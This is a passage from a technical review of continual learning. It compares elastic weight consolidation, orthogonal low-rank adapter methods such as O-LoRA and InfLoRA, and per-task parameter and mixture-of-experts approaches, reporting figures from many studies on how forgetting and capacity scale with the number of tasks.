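of its error on a new pattern. Setting M = 1 gives back the 1/(t+1) of the single weight. Once t is well beyond M, the new information that the network can store falls as 1/t, a power law. A wider network postpones the decline but does not prevent it. With 100 hidden units the fraction is 50% after 100 tasks and 9% after 1,000.

Their experiments show the same dependence on size when tasks have little in common. Over ten shuffled-digit tasks, a network with one hidden layer and EWC reached 44% final accuracy with 12,700 weights, 60% with 25,400 and 76% with 50,800. When the tasks were pairs of classes from CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, and the network worked on features from a frozen backbone, accuracy was about the same with 82,000 weights (85.0%) as with 1.5 million (84.7%).

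Raghunathan and colleagues also extended the digit sequence to 50 tasks. In two fixed-size networks, accuracy and the number of weights still free to change both fell steadily, even though importance was a decayed average. A network that could add units as it learned stayed accurate longest, but its accuracy had also fallen to about 48% by the end.

### Ten kitchens against a hundred

The kitchen benchmark of Tomilin and colleagues shows how misleading a short test of EWC can be. The score is the average over all tasks after the last one, and 1 is the best a single agent could do alone. These are results on the easiest kitchens:

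| Tasks | EWC | Online EWC (decay 0.9) |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.60 | 1.55 |
| 20 | 1.00 | 1.61 |
| 100 | 0.23 | 1.45 |

At ten tasks the difference is within the margin of error. At a hundred, online EWC scores six times as high.

EWC scored low because its agents learned new kitchens poorly, not because they forgot old ones. Over 20 kitchens its forgetting was 0.02, on a scale where 0 means that agents kept every skill, while plain fine-tuning scored 0.70. Tomilin and colleagues also compare the learning curve on each task with that of agents starting from scratch, and a negative value means slower learning. EWC scored −0.58 and online EWC −0.21. In a 100-task run on harder kitchens, EWC's average score stopped rising after about 20 tasks, while online EWC's rose to the end. The figures in the table fit this account, since agents that scored 1.00 on their first 20 kitchens and zero on the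 other 80 would average 0.20, close to the observed 0.23.

Decay may not explain all of the improvement. The benchmark's standard EWC keeps a separate penalty for each task, centred on that task's weights, whereas its online version uses one penalty centred on the latest weights. Because the methods differ in both decay and the form of the penalty, the test does not isolate the effect of either.

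Online EWC succeeded even though the single-weight model predicts that the weights should have retained almost nothing from the earliest kitchens. Forgetting requires later tasks to pull the weights elsewhere. In small kitchens the same features tend to work across layouts, as Tomilin and colleagues observe, so later tasks pull less. Each kitchen also had its own output layer, which later training did not change. A sequence of tasks with conflicting requirements would be a harder test of decay.

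Peire and colleagues measured this stiffening directly in a small network trained to classify emotions from brain recordings, with each new person as a task. Under Synaptic Intelligence, the importance scores grew roughly linearly with the number of people, and the weights changed much less with each new person. On one of their two datasets, EWC cut the loss of accuracy on earlier people from 30 points to 14, but final accuracy stayed at 52%. The protected model had less to forget because it had learned less about each person. They used online EWC with a decay of 0.9, so decaying old importance scores doesn't guarantee the network enough room to learn when people differ this much.

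### Too weak to retain, too strong to learn

A weaker penalty leaves more room for learning, but it may then fail to protect anything. Doherty, Lee and Gomes (2025), in *CLOFAI*, trained an image classifier on five tasks. Each was to tell real photographs from the output of a different image generator. They ran EWC at two strengths a thousandfold apart. Averaged over the five tasks, accuracy in percent was:

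| Training | Just after learning each task | After all five tasks |
|---|---|---|
| No protection | 78.1 | 61.0 |
| EWC, strength 100,000 | 77.9 | 61.7 |
| EWC, strength 100 million | 71.8 | 61.6 |
| All data so far | 73.0 | 72.8 |

The weaker penalty made almost no difference. The stronger one lowered accuracy on new tasks by six points and did not improve accuracy at the end. Neither came close to the accuracy of training on all the data. Each row comes from a single run, so gaps of less than a point mean little. Doherty and colleagues suspect that the same weights matter to all five tasks. If so, a weak penalty lets new training overwrite those weights, a strong one blocks learning of the new task, and the remaining weights cannot compensate.

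Where a workable penalty strength exists, it depends on the length of the sequence. In *Cross-User Adaptation for sEMG Gesture Recognition via Continual Learning*, Ramakrishnan, Mishra and colleagues (2026) trained networks to recognise hand gestures from the muscle signals of 27 people, one person after another. They first tuned the strength on six people, but the values they found did not carry over to the full sequence. Strong penalties stopped the network from learning new tasks, which the researchers detected by checking whether it could still fit its last ten. They settled on 30, the largest strength that kept the network learning to the end.

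In the single-weight example, the accumulated importance is 5 when the sixth person arrives and 26 when the 27th arrives. For the weight to be as free to change for the 27th person as for the sixth, the penalty strength would have to fall to about a fifth of its tuned value. That would also weaken the protection of everyone seen early on, which a trial with six people does not reveal. At a strength of 30, accuracy on earlier people still fell by about 16 points, compared with 4 to 6 with rehearsal.

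The weakness is greatest in class-incremental learning, where EWC barely improved on plain training over ten tasks from CIFAR-100. Ramakrishnan and colleagues saw much the same with only three tasks, each adding a new set of gestures:

| Network | Plain training | EWC | Rehearsal |
|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM (a standard recurrent network) | 67.9% | 67.9% | 83.3% |
| HGRN (a newer recurrent design) | 65.9% | 68.2% | 81.6% |

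Three tasks are too few for importance to build up much, so this failure has little to do with sequence length. It keeps performance low from the start.

### The case for weight penalties

A weight penalty stores no past data, so no one's recordings need to stay on the device, which matters for medical signals. In its online form, the memory it uses doesn't grow with the number of tasks. The networks in the gesture study had 339,000 and 538,000 weights. Two extra numbers per weight come to about 3 to 4 megabytes at standard precision, while the rehearsal buffer took 20 megabytes. However, final accuracy was 8 to 15 points lower with the penalty. For very large models, the penalty can also take more memory than rehearsal, because two extra copies of the weights can be bigger than any reasonable buffer, unless training changes only a small part of the network.

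Penalty methods do much better when the task's identity is available at test time and the tasks are similar. Online EWC nearly matched the best of the eight methods that Tomilin and colleagues tested on easy kitchens. Penalties can also work alongside other mechanisms. Zhang and colleagues improved their results by including Synaptic Intelligence in a combined method.

There is also theoretical support for a penalty that grows. Levinstein and colleagues proved it for linear regression with tasks in random order and a shared solution w\*. Their penalty is the simplest possible, with equal stiffness for every weight and the latest weights as its centre. If R measures the scale of the data, a fixed strength of R²(ln T − 1) guarantees an average loss of at most 5 ln T/T, times a factor ‖w₀ − w\*‖²R² that depends on the starting weights w₀. A rising strength,

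$$\lambda_t=\frac{13R^2}{3}\cdot\frac{T+1}{T-t+2}$$

improves the guarantee to 20/(T + 1), times the same factor, and so reaches the best possible rate, 1/T. The practical difference is small at first, since the two guarantees are 0.23 and 0.20 at a hundred tasks. Training each task for a limited number of steps acts as a similar penalty, and the matching schedule then shortens training as the sequence goes on.

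The recommended schedule also grows stiffer with each task, as EWC does, but most of the increase comes near the end. For 100 tasks and R = 1, its strength starts at 4.3, reaches 8.4 at the halfway point and climbs to 219 at the last task. In the single-weight example, EWC's accumulated importance is 49 at the 50th task, and the schedule constrains the weight less than EWC does from the 6th task to the 97th. The schedule also requires knowing the number of tasks, T, in advance, which a learner facing an open-ended stream does not. Levinstein and colleagues proved their results but did not test the schedule on neural networks.

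The proof relies heavily on the assumption of a shared solution. If some w\* solves every task, each task brings the weights closer to it, so later tasks need smaller corrections and a stronger penalty does little harm. When each new task requires different changes to the weights, the corrections do not shrink, and a rising penalty blocks learning that the model still needs. The 1/T rate is also no longer a reason to prefer a penalty, since Schliserman and Koren have proved that plain sequential training reaches it too.

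## Orthogonal low-rank updates

A diagonal weight penalty such as EWC protects weights one at a time, but a layer's output depends on combinations of weights. Suppose a layer computes w₁h₁ + w₂h₂, and every input from the old tasks has h₁ = h₂. Raising w₁ by 0.3 and lowering w₂ by 0.3 then leaves every old output unchanged. EWC would resist both changes, because both weights matter to the old tasks. Orthogonal methods protect only the directions that old tasks use and leave the others free. This avoids EWC's problem of weights becoming gradually harder to change, but a layer has a fixed number of directions, so fewer remain free as tasks use them up.

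### Gradient projection

A layer with weight matrix W turns an input vector h into Wh. If training changes W by ΔW, the output for h changes by ΔW h. An old input therefore keeps its output exactly when every row of ΔW is orthogonal to it. Let the columns of M be perpendicular unit vectors that span the old inputs. The learner can enforce the condition by removing part of each training step:

$$\Delta W\ \leftarrow\ \Delta W-\Delta W\,M M^{\top}$$

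In the two-weight layer, M is the single column (0.71, 0.71). Suppose the new task's step is (0.8, 0.2). The projection subtracts 0.5 from each entry and leaves (0.3, −0.3). On the old input (1, 1), the original step would have changed the output by 1.0, and the projected step does not change it. On a new input (1, 0), the change shrinks from 0.8 to 0.3, so the layer learns the new task more slowly. If all the new inputs also had h₁ = h₂, this layer could not learn the task.

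In a deep network, the protection carries over from layer to layer. If the first layer's outputs on old inputs stay the same, the second layer's inputs do too, so its M remains valid. *Gated Integration of Low-Rank Adaptation for Continual Learning of Language Models* (Liang and Li, 2025) proves this for the small networks in its method.

Gradient projection memory is one such method. After each task, it collects the inputs to each layer and subtracts the part that M, its set of protected directions, already covers. A singular value decomposition (SVD) then ranks the remaining directions by how much of the inputs they account for, and the method adds to M the fewest directions that bring the covered share above a chosen threshold. M therefore grows with the variety of the inputs, and a task that resembles an earlier one may add little. The directions left out stay unprotected, so small changes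 along them can still add up over a long sequence of tasks.

For one training example, the gradient with respect to W is ghᵀ, where h is the layer's input and g is the error signal at its output. Every row is a multiple of h, so a step orthogonal to the old inputs is also orthogonal to the old gradients. Some methods store old gradients to keep new steps orthogonal to them, but Wang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Orthogonal Subspace Learning for Language Model Continual Learning*, consider that impractical for models with billions of parameters.

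### O-LoRA and InfLoRA

Wang and colleagues proposed O-LoRA (orthogonal low-rank adaptation) as a cheaper substitute. They assume that a task's trained LoRA factors already capture its main update directions, so the learner needs no stored inputs or gradients. Each new task t gets a fresh pair of factors, B_t and A_t, while earlier pairs stay frozen. The learner minimises

$$-\sum_{(x,y)\in D_t}\log p(y\mid x)\;+\;\lambda\sum_{i<t}\big\|B_i^{\top}B_t\big\|_F^2$$

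The first term is the ordinary loss. The penalty sums the squared entries of B_iᵀB_t, which are the inner products of old and new columns, so it is zero only when every new column is orthogonal to every old one. At test time the model uses the sum of all the pairs and needs no task identity. The learner can merge old pairs into the main weights, but it has to keep every B_i because the next task's penalty uses them all.

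Later papers apply the penalty to different factors. Wang and colleagues write the update as AB and penalise A, the output-side factor, which most papers call B. *Orthogonal Low-rank Adaptation in Lie Groups for Continual Learning* (2025) also penalises this factor but calls it B. *CoDe-LoRA* (Liu, Fang and He, 2026), *Beyond Endpoint Scores* (Choi, 2026) and *Can a Language Model Continually Learn Facts in its Weights?* (O'Neill, Kirkby and colleagues, 2026) penalise the input-side factor instead. Experiments labelled "O-LoRA" therefore test two different methods.

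Neither version meets the condition for gradient projection. The new pair changes the output for an old input h by B_tA_th. Under the output-side penalty, B_t writes into directions that earlier updates did not use, but A_th is generally not zero, so the output still changes. Under the input-side penalty, A_t ignores the directions that earlier updates read from, but h usually has components outside them. *SeqLoRA* (Parsa, Simsar and colleagues, 2026) shows that, for a linear model with orthogonal input-side factors, later tasks disturb an old one only through the part of its inputs that its own factor does not cover. A low-rank adapter therefore gives weak protection to a task whose inputs spread over many directions.

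InfLoRA, which Liang and Li had introduced in *InfLoRA* (2024), returns to the gradient projection condition. Before task t begins, the learner chooses an A_t whose rows are orthogonal to the gradients of the old tasks. It then freezes A_t and trains only B_t. If G is the gradient for the full matrix and η the learning rate, a training step changes B_t by −ηGA_tᵀ, and so changes W by

$$-\eta\,G\,A_t^{\top}A_t$$

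When the rows of A_t are perpendicular unit vectors, A_tᵀA_t projects onto their span. Training only B_t is then equivalent to training the whole matrix with its updates restricted to r directions orthogonal to the old inputs.

The learner has to fix those directions before training, and Parsa and colleagues argue that this limits how well each adapter can fit its task. InfLoRA can also need a lot of memory. In *Subspace Geometry Governs Catastrophic Forgetting in Low-Rank Adaptation*, Steele (2026) tried to include it in a comparison but ran out of memory.

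Liang and Li compared InfLoRA and O-LoRA on 15 mixed language tasks, including summarisation and information extraction, with T5-large as the backbone. In one task order, InfLoRA ended with an average score of 39.8 and O-LoRA with 26.4. Forgetting was also lower with InfLoRA, at 7.6 against 19.2. On a sequence of 15 classification tasks, the scores were closer, at 75.2 for InfLoRA and 71.0 for O-LoRA.

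### How many tasks fit

Strict orthogonality gives each task r directions of its own, and a space of d dimensions has only d mutually orthogonal directions. At most d/r tasks fit, rounded down:

| Layer width d | Rank r | Tasks that fit |
|---|---|---|
| 768 | 4 | 192 |
| 768 | 16 | 48 |
| 2,560 | 32 | 80 |
| 4,096 | 8 | 512 |
| 4,096 | 32 | 128 |

For a matrix that is not square, d is the output width if the constraint applies to B and the input width if it applies to A. Gradient projection uses up directions at a different rate, which depends on how many new input directions each task adds.

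A layer loses flexibility well before it reaches the limit. After t tasks, the projection removes a fraction tr/d of the squared length of an update in a random direction. At width 768 and rank 4, that fraction is 13% after 25 tasks and 52% after 100. At the limit, the projection removes the whole update, so the layer can't learn anything more.

Orthogonality also limits methods that don't keep a separate adapter for each task. *Sculpting Subspaces*, for example, describes a method that avoids storage growth by adding no parameters as tasks arrive. The method uses SVD to find the parts of the weights that encode earlier knowledge and keeps all new updates strictly orthogonal to them, so later tasks cannot use any direction it preserves.

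O-LoRA has no hard limit on the number of tasks because it only penalizes overlap between their updates. A new task can reuse a direction from earlier tasks if doing so lowers the task loss by more than it raises the penalty. Overlap becomes unavoidable in long sequences. A hundred tasks at rank 32 need 3,200 directions, more than a layer of width 2,560 has. The squared cosines between one direction and all the others must then add up to at least 3,200/2,560 − 1 = 0.25 on average. Exceeding the layer's width by this much forces only moderate interference.

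### Measurements of overlap and retention

The original tests favoured O-LoRA. Wang and colleagues trained T5-large on a short benchmark of text-classification tasks and on a longer sequence of 15 tasks. The final accuracies, in percent, are averages over three task orders:

| Training | Short benchmark | 15 tasks |
|---|---|---|
| One adapter for all tasks in turn | 43.7 | 1.6 |
| New adapter per task, no penalty | 66.4 | 61.2 |
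| O-LoRA | 75.8 | 69.6 |
| All tasks at once | 80.0 | 76.5 |

The orthogonality penalty added 8 to 9 points at both sequence lengths. In the longer sequence, though, most of the improvement over a single adapter came from giving each task its own adapter and freezing the old ones. The gap between O-LoRA and joint training also widened, from 4.2 to 6.9 points, and accuracy over 15 tasks ranged from 64.8% to 72.3% depending on task order.

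Choi tracked the overlap over a longer stream of 24 tasks, each containing up to 200 facts that had changed in Wikidata, a public database, during one month of 2024 or 2025. The squared overlap between each new input-side factor and the earlier ones rose almost linearly, from 0.0020 in the second month to 0.0476 in the 23rd. Retention, averaged over the whole stream, was 0.644 with O-LoRA and 0.657 with plain sequential LoRA, so the penalty did not help.

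Choi interprets the rise in overlap as consistent with growing pressure on the available directions, but warns that it does not establish a general mechanism and could depend on the training settings. The test is also unusually repetitive because one type of relation dominates the stream. Overlap jumped to 0.2017 in the last month, but Choi left that month out of the fitted line because it had only 147 training records.

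The logged figure could also have grown because there were more adapters. Its formula suggests that it sums over all earlier adapters, so it would grow even if the overlap with each one stayed constant. Twenty-two earlier months at 0.0020 each would give 0.044, close to the observed 0.0476. Twenty-four tasks at rank 8 would also need only 192 directions. The measurement shows that a soft penalty leaves some overlap with every earlier task, but not that the layer was running out of unused directions.

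In other settings, there may be little overlap for the penalty to remove. O'Neill and colleagues wrote 20 invented facts into the language model Qwen3-4B one at a time, adding a new rank-16 adapter for each fact while earlier adapters stayed frozen and active. The control set the penalty strength to zero and was otherwise identical. They measured overlap on a scale from 0 (orthogonal) to 1 (identical).

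| | No penalty | O-LoRA |
|---|---|---|
| Mean overlap between adapters | 0.0076 | 0.0029 |
| Accuracy on questions that apply earlier facts | 44.4% | 46.7% |

The penalty more than halved the overlap, but the difference in accuracy across three runs was too small to establish a benefit. The control's overlap was already at about chance level. On this scale, two random subspaces of dimension r in a space of dimension d overlap by r/d on average, which is 0.005 to 0.008 for rank 16 and a width of two to three thousand.

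Something else therefore caused most of the forgetting in this experiment. The form of the training data mattered far more. In O'Neill and colleagues' main comparison, accuracy on earlier facts after all 20 writes was 1% when training repeated a single statement of each fact and 46% when it used varied examples.

Steele found no significant gain from O-LoRA on images either. In a sequence of ten tasks from CIFAR-100, forgetting was 13.5% with ordinary rank-8 LoRA and 12.9% with O-LoRA (p = 0.73 over five runs). An EWC-style penalty on the LoRA weights reduced forgetting to 9.0%. Steele argues that ordinary LoRA updates were already so close to orthogonal that the explicit constraint made little difference.

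The measured angles only partly support this explanation. The mean angle between the tasks' gradient subspaces was about 60 degrees under both methods. Two directions at 60 degrees still share a quarter of their squared length, which is far from orthogonal. O-LoRA hardly changed the angle, so the experiment cannot show what greater separation would have achieved. Steele's synthetic tests also complicate the explanation, because forgetting increased as tasks became more separate, which Steele attributes to dissimilar tasks being harder to retain.

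### The cost of keeping related tasks apart

Even with plenty of free directions, orthogonality can prevent tasks from helping one another. Two tasks that both require judging the sentiment of a review may need much the same change to the weights. Under strict orthogonality, the second task has to find a different solution. Liu, Fang and He measure how much this discards. Let ΔW\* be the update that a task would learn without a constraint, and let P be the projection onto the input directions that earlier adapters use. The share of the update that strict orthogonality removes is

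$$s_t=\frac{\|\Delta W^{*}P\|_F^2}{\|\Delta W^{*}\|_F^2}$$

The more closely tasks are related, the larger the share of the learned update that tends to lie in earlier directions. In a test with T5-large, this share was 5.1% to 5.6% without the penalty and about 0.5% with it. Liu, Fang and He also tested each model on the next task before training on it, to measure how much earlier learning carries over. The average score was 43.7 with the penalty and 49.5 without. This small part of the update seems to have carried a good deal of reusable knowledge, although the comparison used one task order and one random seed.

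The proposed fixes address different problems. *Soft Orthogonal Low-Rank Adaptation for Knowledge Sharing* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026) relaxes the orthogonality constraint so that tasks can share knowledge. CoDe-LoRA (Liu, Fang and He) combines a shared adapter that accumulates knowledge from all tasks with a separate adapter for each task. A router compares each input with stored task averages, and the model falls back on the shared adapter if no task matches closely enough.

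On the 15-task sequence with T5-large, the parts contributed very unequally:

| Method | Final accuracy |
|---|---|
| Shared adapter alone | 65.0% |
| O-LoRA | 69.6% |
| Separate adapters alone | 76.5% |
| CoDe-LoRA (both) | 79.1% |

Most of CoDe-LoRA's improvement over O-LoRA comes from its separate adapters, which share nothing. The shared adapter alone did worse than O-LoRA. It still projects each new update away from the main directions it already holds, so it does not fully remove the constraint it is meant to fix. Its merging rule also multiplies the old weights by √((t−1)/t) and the new update by 1/√t, so after t tasks each task's contribution has shrunk to 1/√t of its original size, or 32% after ten tasks and 10% after a hundred. On the 15 tasks, CoDe-LoRA's lead over O-LoRA was much smaller with a newer backbone, Qwen3.5-4B (85.1% against 83.3%).

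GainLoRA, the 2025 method of Liang and Li, addresses forgetting and not sharing. In O-LoRA and InfLoRA, every adapter contributes at full strength to every input, so a new adapter can disturb old tasks. GainLoRA multiplies each adapter by a gate, a number between 0 and 1 that a small network computes from the input:

$$W=W_0+\sum_{i=1}^{t} g_i(x)\,B_iA_i$$

The learner has no old examples for training the new gate to close, so it initializes the gate's last layer to be orthogonal to the old tasks' inputs, which makes the gate exactly zero on them. It then uses gradient projection memory to keep the gate's updates orthogonal to those inputs. The new adapter can change freely while the gate keeps the adapter's output near zero on old tasks.

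On the 15 mixed language tasks, adding gates to O-LoRA raised the final score from 26.4 to 47.8 and cut forgetting from 19.2 to 2.3. Without the constraints on the gate's updates, the score fell to 23.0, below plain O-LoRA, so the gain depends on these constraints. On 15 classification tasks, the improvement was smaller, from 71.0 to 73.4.

GainLoRA moves the orthogonality constraint from the adapters into a much smaller network, but the constraint still accumulates, and Liang and Li acknowledge that it may eventually hinder learning new tasks. Related tasks are a particular difficulty because of the gate. If a new task's inputs lay entirely within the directions spanned by old tasks' inputs, its gate would stay at zero and its adapter could not contribute.

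E²-LoRA (2026) addresses the shortage of directions. According to Choi, its developers worry that orthogonal methods spread each task's update over many directions and leave too little room for later tasks. Liu, Okonkwo and colleagues (2026), in *RASP*, describe the remedy as an SVD after each task that ranks the directions by how much of the update they carry, so that the learner can reuse the weak ones. This postpones the shortage when a few directions carry most of each task's update, but it frees little room if all r directions matter.

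*RASP* trains one adapter of fixed size for the whole sequence of tasks. Every input uses all of the adapter's components, so later tasks can build on earlier features, but each training step updates only a few of them. After each task, the method permanently locks one to three important components. It stops locking when few unlocked components remain, so that it can still learn. The method's capacity is limited by the adapter's rank, which is much smaller than the layer's width.

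### Strict orthogonality over many image concepts

The best results for strict orthogonality over longer sequences come from image generation. Parsa and colleagues used a few pictures at a time to teach Stable Diffusion, a text-to-image model, one new concept after another, such as a particular pet, object or style. Their method, SeqLoRA, is quite different from the unprotected sequential baseline of the same name in several language-model papers. After each training step on the input-side factor, their method removes any component in the span of the earlier factors. Unlike InfLoRA, it trains both factors, so the data can influence which of the free directions a concept uses.

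The researchers measured forgetting as the drop in each concept's score between the moment of learning and the end of the sequence. They scored images by their similarity to the original pictures, using features from DINO and CLIP, two pretrained image models:

| Concepts learned | Drop in DINO similarity | Drop in CLIP similarity |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.022 | 0.014 |
| 16 | 0.018 | 0.009 |
| 32 | 0.013 | 0.008 |

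The drop was small and showed no sign of growing with sequence length. The apparent decline is within the margin of error. For longer sequences, up to 101 concepts, Parsa and colleagues report only the quality of the final model. SeqLoRA kept its lead over methods that train adapters separately and then fuse them, two of which ran out of memory before reaching 101. These results suggest that retention held up, but they do not measure forgetting separately beyond 32 concepts.

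None of these runs came close to the capacity limit, which Parsa and colleagues give as 192 concepts for their rank of 4 and a width of 768. Thirty-two concepts take up 128 directions, or 17%, and 101 take up 404, or 53%. In four random orderings of 16 concepts, composition quality varied by 3% or less, so a late position did not noticeably hurt a concept, though this test used only 8% of the directions. The accumulated constraints also added to training time. At 32 concepts, SeqLoRA needed about 660 seconds per concept, against 78 for an independent adapter, partly because it calculates extra gradients to coordinate the two factors.

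The task suits strict separation. Each concept has its own text token in the prompt, which gives the model the equivalent of a task identity, and particular pets or objects have little to gain from sharing an update, since the aim is to keep their appearances apart. When Parsa and colleagues put several similar concepts in one image, the projection reduced the leakage of one concept's appearance into another from 0.434 to 0.386. For dissimilar concepts, leakage was already low and the projection made almost no difference (0.070 against 0.078). Orthogonality therefore helped where tasks would otherwise have interfered, as Steele's account predicts. In language tasks, however, the similarity that causes interference can also make sharing useful.

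## Separate parameters for each task and mixture-of-experts routing

A learner can avoid running short of free directions by giving each task its own weights and freezing them after training on that task. Its answers on old tasks then stay exactly the same, provided that it applies the right weights to each input. However, the model either grows with every task or runs out of spare weights, and most of these methods need a task label for each input at test time.

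### New columns, pruned weights and masks

Rusu, Rabinowitz and colleagues (2016), in *Progressive Neural Networks*, train a new network, which they call a column, for every task. They freeze all earlier columns and let the new one read their internal features through extra connections. Layer i of column k computes

$$h_{k,i}=f\Big(W_{k,i}\,h_{k,i-1}+\sum_{j=1}^{k-1}U_{k,j,i}\,h_{j,i-1}\Big)$$

Here h is a layer's output, W holds the column's own weights, U holds the lateral weights from column j, and f is a nonlinear function. Information flows only from older columns to newer ones, so what column k learns cannot affect column j.

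If all layers have the same width, column k needs k weight matrices per layer, one of its own and k − 1 lateral ones. Ten tasks need 55 matrices per layer in total, and a hundred need 5,050. Rusu and colleagues reduce the lateral part by first projecting all earlier features into a smaller space, but the width of the projection matrix equals the number of earlier features, so it also grows with the number of tasks.

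Each extra column also helped less than the one before. On Atari games, Rusu and colleagues measured the average score during training as a percentage of that of a single network trained only on the target game. Two columns averaged 132%, three 140% and four 141%. The researchers also found that the network used only a fraction of its new capacity, and that this fraction shrank as they added columns.

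*LLM-Guided Compositional Continual Learning for Robot Manipulation with Gated Low-Rank Experts* (2026) keeps the frozen columns but replaces each lateral matrix with two thin ones. At width 256 and rank 8, this reduces each connection from 65,536 entries to 4,096. Each connection also has a gate between 0 and 1, because features from unrelated tasks act as noise and can make the new column perform worse than a network trained only on its task.

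*PackNet* (Mallya and Lazebnik, 2017) keeps the size of the network fixed. It trains the network on a task, sets the smallest weights to zero, retrains briefly to recover the lost accuracy, and freezes the weights that remain. Training on the next task can use the frozen weights but changes only the zeroed ones. For each weight, the method needs to store only the index of the task that first used it, because all later tasks use it too. With a hundred tasks, the index takes seven bits, compared with 32 for the weight itself.

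What runs out is the supply of free weights. Mallya and Lazebnik used an image network with about 134 million weights available for pruning. They freed half of them after the first task. Each later task then kept a quarter of the free weights and returned the rest, so the supply shrank by a quarter every time:

| Tasks added after the first | Free weights left |
|---|---|
| 1 | 50 million |
| 3 | 28 million |
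| 10 | 3.8 million |
| 30 | 12,000 |
| 63 | fewer than one |

They added three tasks, and the last three rows of the table extend their rule to more tasks. Accuracy fell early as free weights ran short. Error on a car-recognition task was 16.0% when it came first after the initial task, 18.3% when it came second and 19.9% when it came third. Heavier pruning would slow the decline. When they pruned 90% of a task's weights, car-recognition error rose only from 15.8% to 17.8%, but at that rate about 1,800 weights would remain free after a hundred tasks.

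Wortsman, Ramanujan and colleagues (2020), in *Supermasks in Superposition*, never train the weights at all. They fix a random network W and learn a mask Mⁱ of zeros and ones for each task i, which switches individual connections on or off:

$$p=f(x,\;W\odot M^{i})$$

There are far more possible masks than any sequence of tasks could use, but storage grows with every task. Without compression, a mask takes one bit per weight, so 2,500 masks take as much space as 78 ordinary networks. Masks still compare well with training a separate network for each task. On ImageNet split into 100 tasks of ten classes, with the task's identity given, the masks reached 89.6% accuracy and took 195 megabytes, while a hundred separately trained networks reached 92.6% and took 10.2 gigabytes.

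### Identifying the task and answering within it

Progressive networks and PackNet need the task's identity to select a column or a mask. Mallya and Lazebnik tried to remove this requirement by pruning whole filters (groups of weights that each detect one feature), so that a single pass could produce answers for every task. They could free only about 30% of the filters, enough for one additional task.

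When nobody supplies the identity, the model has to work it out. Kim, Xiao and colleagues (2022), in *A Theoretical Study on Solving Continual Learning*, split the class-incremental problem into two factors:

$$P(\text{class } j \text{ of task } k\mid x)=P(\text{class } j\mid \text{task } k,\,x)\;\times\;P(\text{task } k\mid x)$$

If a model identifies the right task for 80% of inputs and then picks the right class for 95% of those, its accuracy is 76%. Freezing weights preserves the model's ability to pick the right class within a task, which is all that a task-incremental test measures, but it doesn't help the model identify the task.

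Kim and colleagues also prove that identifying the task is equivalent, up to a constant factor, to out-of-distribution detection, in which a model judges whether an input resembles its training data. Suppose each of T tasks has a detector whose cross-entropy loss is at most δ. Their theorem then limits the loss in identifying the task to

$$e^{\delta}\,T\,(1-e^{-\delta})$$

At δ = 0.01 this is a loss of 0.10 for ten tasks, which corresponds to a probability of about 90% on the right task, and a loss of 1.0 for a hundred tasks, which corresponds to about 37%. These are worst cases, but the problem gets harder even if the detectors do not get worse, because every additional task adds another detector that might wrongly accept the input.

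The supermask method can identify the task from the model's confidence. It mixes all the masks in equal proportions, runs the input through the mixture, and computes the entropy of the prediction, which is low when the model is confident. It then calculates how the entropy would change if each mask had a little more weight, and selects the mask that would reduce it fastest. This takes one gradient calculation however many tasks there are.

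Wortsman and colleagues tested this on a sequence of 2,500 shuffled-digit tasks. The model saw a single image, without its task identity, and had to choose among 25,000 classes. Accuracy was 93.49% after 500 tasks and 93.45% after 2,500, compared with 94.71% for separately trained networks.

These tasks are unusually easy to tell apart because two random shuffles have almost nothing in common, but the result still depended on adding output units that belonged to no class. Each mask learns to suppress the extra units on its own task's data, which also helps identify the right mask. In a larger network with 200 output units, accuracy went from 96.3% at ten tasks to 95.7% at 250. With 25 units, it fell from 82.3% to 57.0%. To distinguish images rotated in ten-degree steps, the researchers needed a batch of 128 images from the same task. They also report that task inference fails on harder and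 less uniform problems, where a mask can be overconfident on inputs from other tasks.

Detectors can use more information than confidence alone. Lin, Shao and colleagues (2023) point out in *Class Incremental Learning via Likelihood Ratio Based Task Prediction* that a continual learner has information about the other tasks it has learned and may have stored some of their examples, whereas an ordinary out-of-distribution detector has no information about the outside data.

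The number of similar tasks can affect routing accuracy more than the total number of tasks. *Semantic Adapter Routing with Fine-Tuning Task Embeddings* (2026) compares an input's text embedding (a vector that represents its meaning) with a stored average for each task, and selects the adapter with the nearest average. Selection accuracy levelled off at 89.7% after about 20 of the 44 tasks had been added. Most errors were confusions between closely related tasks, so adding dissimilar tasks caused few new errors.

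### How CaRE combines experts

A mixture-of-experts avoids relying on a single choice. A router gives scores to several modules, the experts, and the model adds up their outputs in proportion to the scores. CaRE, which *Scaling Continual Learning to 300+ Tasks with Bi-Level Routing Mixture-of-Experts* introduced, applies this idea twice in every layer. Its backbone is a frozen vision transformer, an image network with 12 layers. For each new task, every layer gains three trainable parts, while those of earlier tasks stay frozen:

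- a class perceptron, a linear layer that guesses which of the task's classes the image shows;
- a router, a linear layer that scores the adapters of the new task and all earlier ones;
- an adapter, which serves as the task's expert.

When an image arrives, each layer takes four steps:

1. Each class perceptron converts the layer's summary of the image into probabilities s over its own classes. CaRE then computes their entropy,

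$$H_t=-\sum_{j} s_{t,j}\log s_{t,j}$$

For a task with ten classes, the entropy ranges from 0, when the perceptron assigns all the probability to one class, to 2.3, when it assigns every class the same probability.

2. CaRE selects the two routers whose class perceptrons have the lowest entropy.
3. Each selected router scores the experts of its own task and all earlier ones. CaRE keeps the three with the highest scores, rescales the scores to add up to one, and sums the experts' outputs with those weights.
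4. It adds the results from the two routers to the output of a shared expert, which is always active.

Suppose the entropies after five tasks are 1.9, 0.4, 2.1, 0.9 and 1.7. CaRE selects routers 2 and 4. Router 2 can score only experts 1 and 2 and might give them 0.3 and 0.7. Router 4 might give 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6 to experts 1, 2 and 4. The combined output is 0.4 times expert 1, 1.0 times expert 2 and 0.6 times expert 4, plus the shared expert.

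During training, the newest router always takes one of the two places and an older router usually takes the other, so the new adapter learns to work with existing experts. Each class perceptron also learns to imitate the last layer's predictions, because features in early layers predict the class poorly.

The shared expert starts as an adapter trained on the first task. For later tasks it follows a moving average,

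$$\delta_s\leftarrow 0.999\,\delta_s+0.001\,\delta_t$$

where δ_s stands for its parameters and δ_t for those of an adapter trained on task t. If this update happens once per task, the first task still accounts for 91% of the shared expert after a hundred tasks and 74% after 301. It would then add little knowledge from later tasks.

CaRE's developers measured how often the selection included the true task's router and expert. They used the sequence of 301 tasks and tested the model at three points along it. These are the results, in percent:

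| Tasks learned | Right router among two, layer 3 | Right router among two, layer 12 | Right expert among three, layer 12 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 55.0 | 92.3 | 96.7 |
| 100 | 33.5 | 85.1 | 90.2 |
| 301 | 27.4 | 80.6 | 85.8 |

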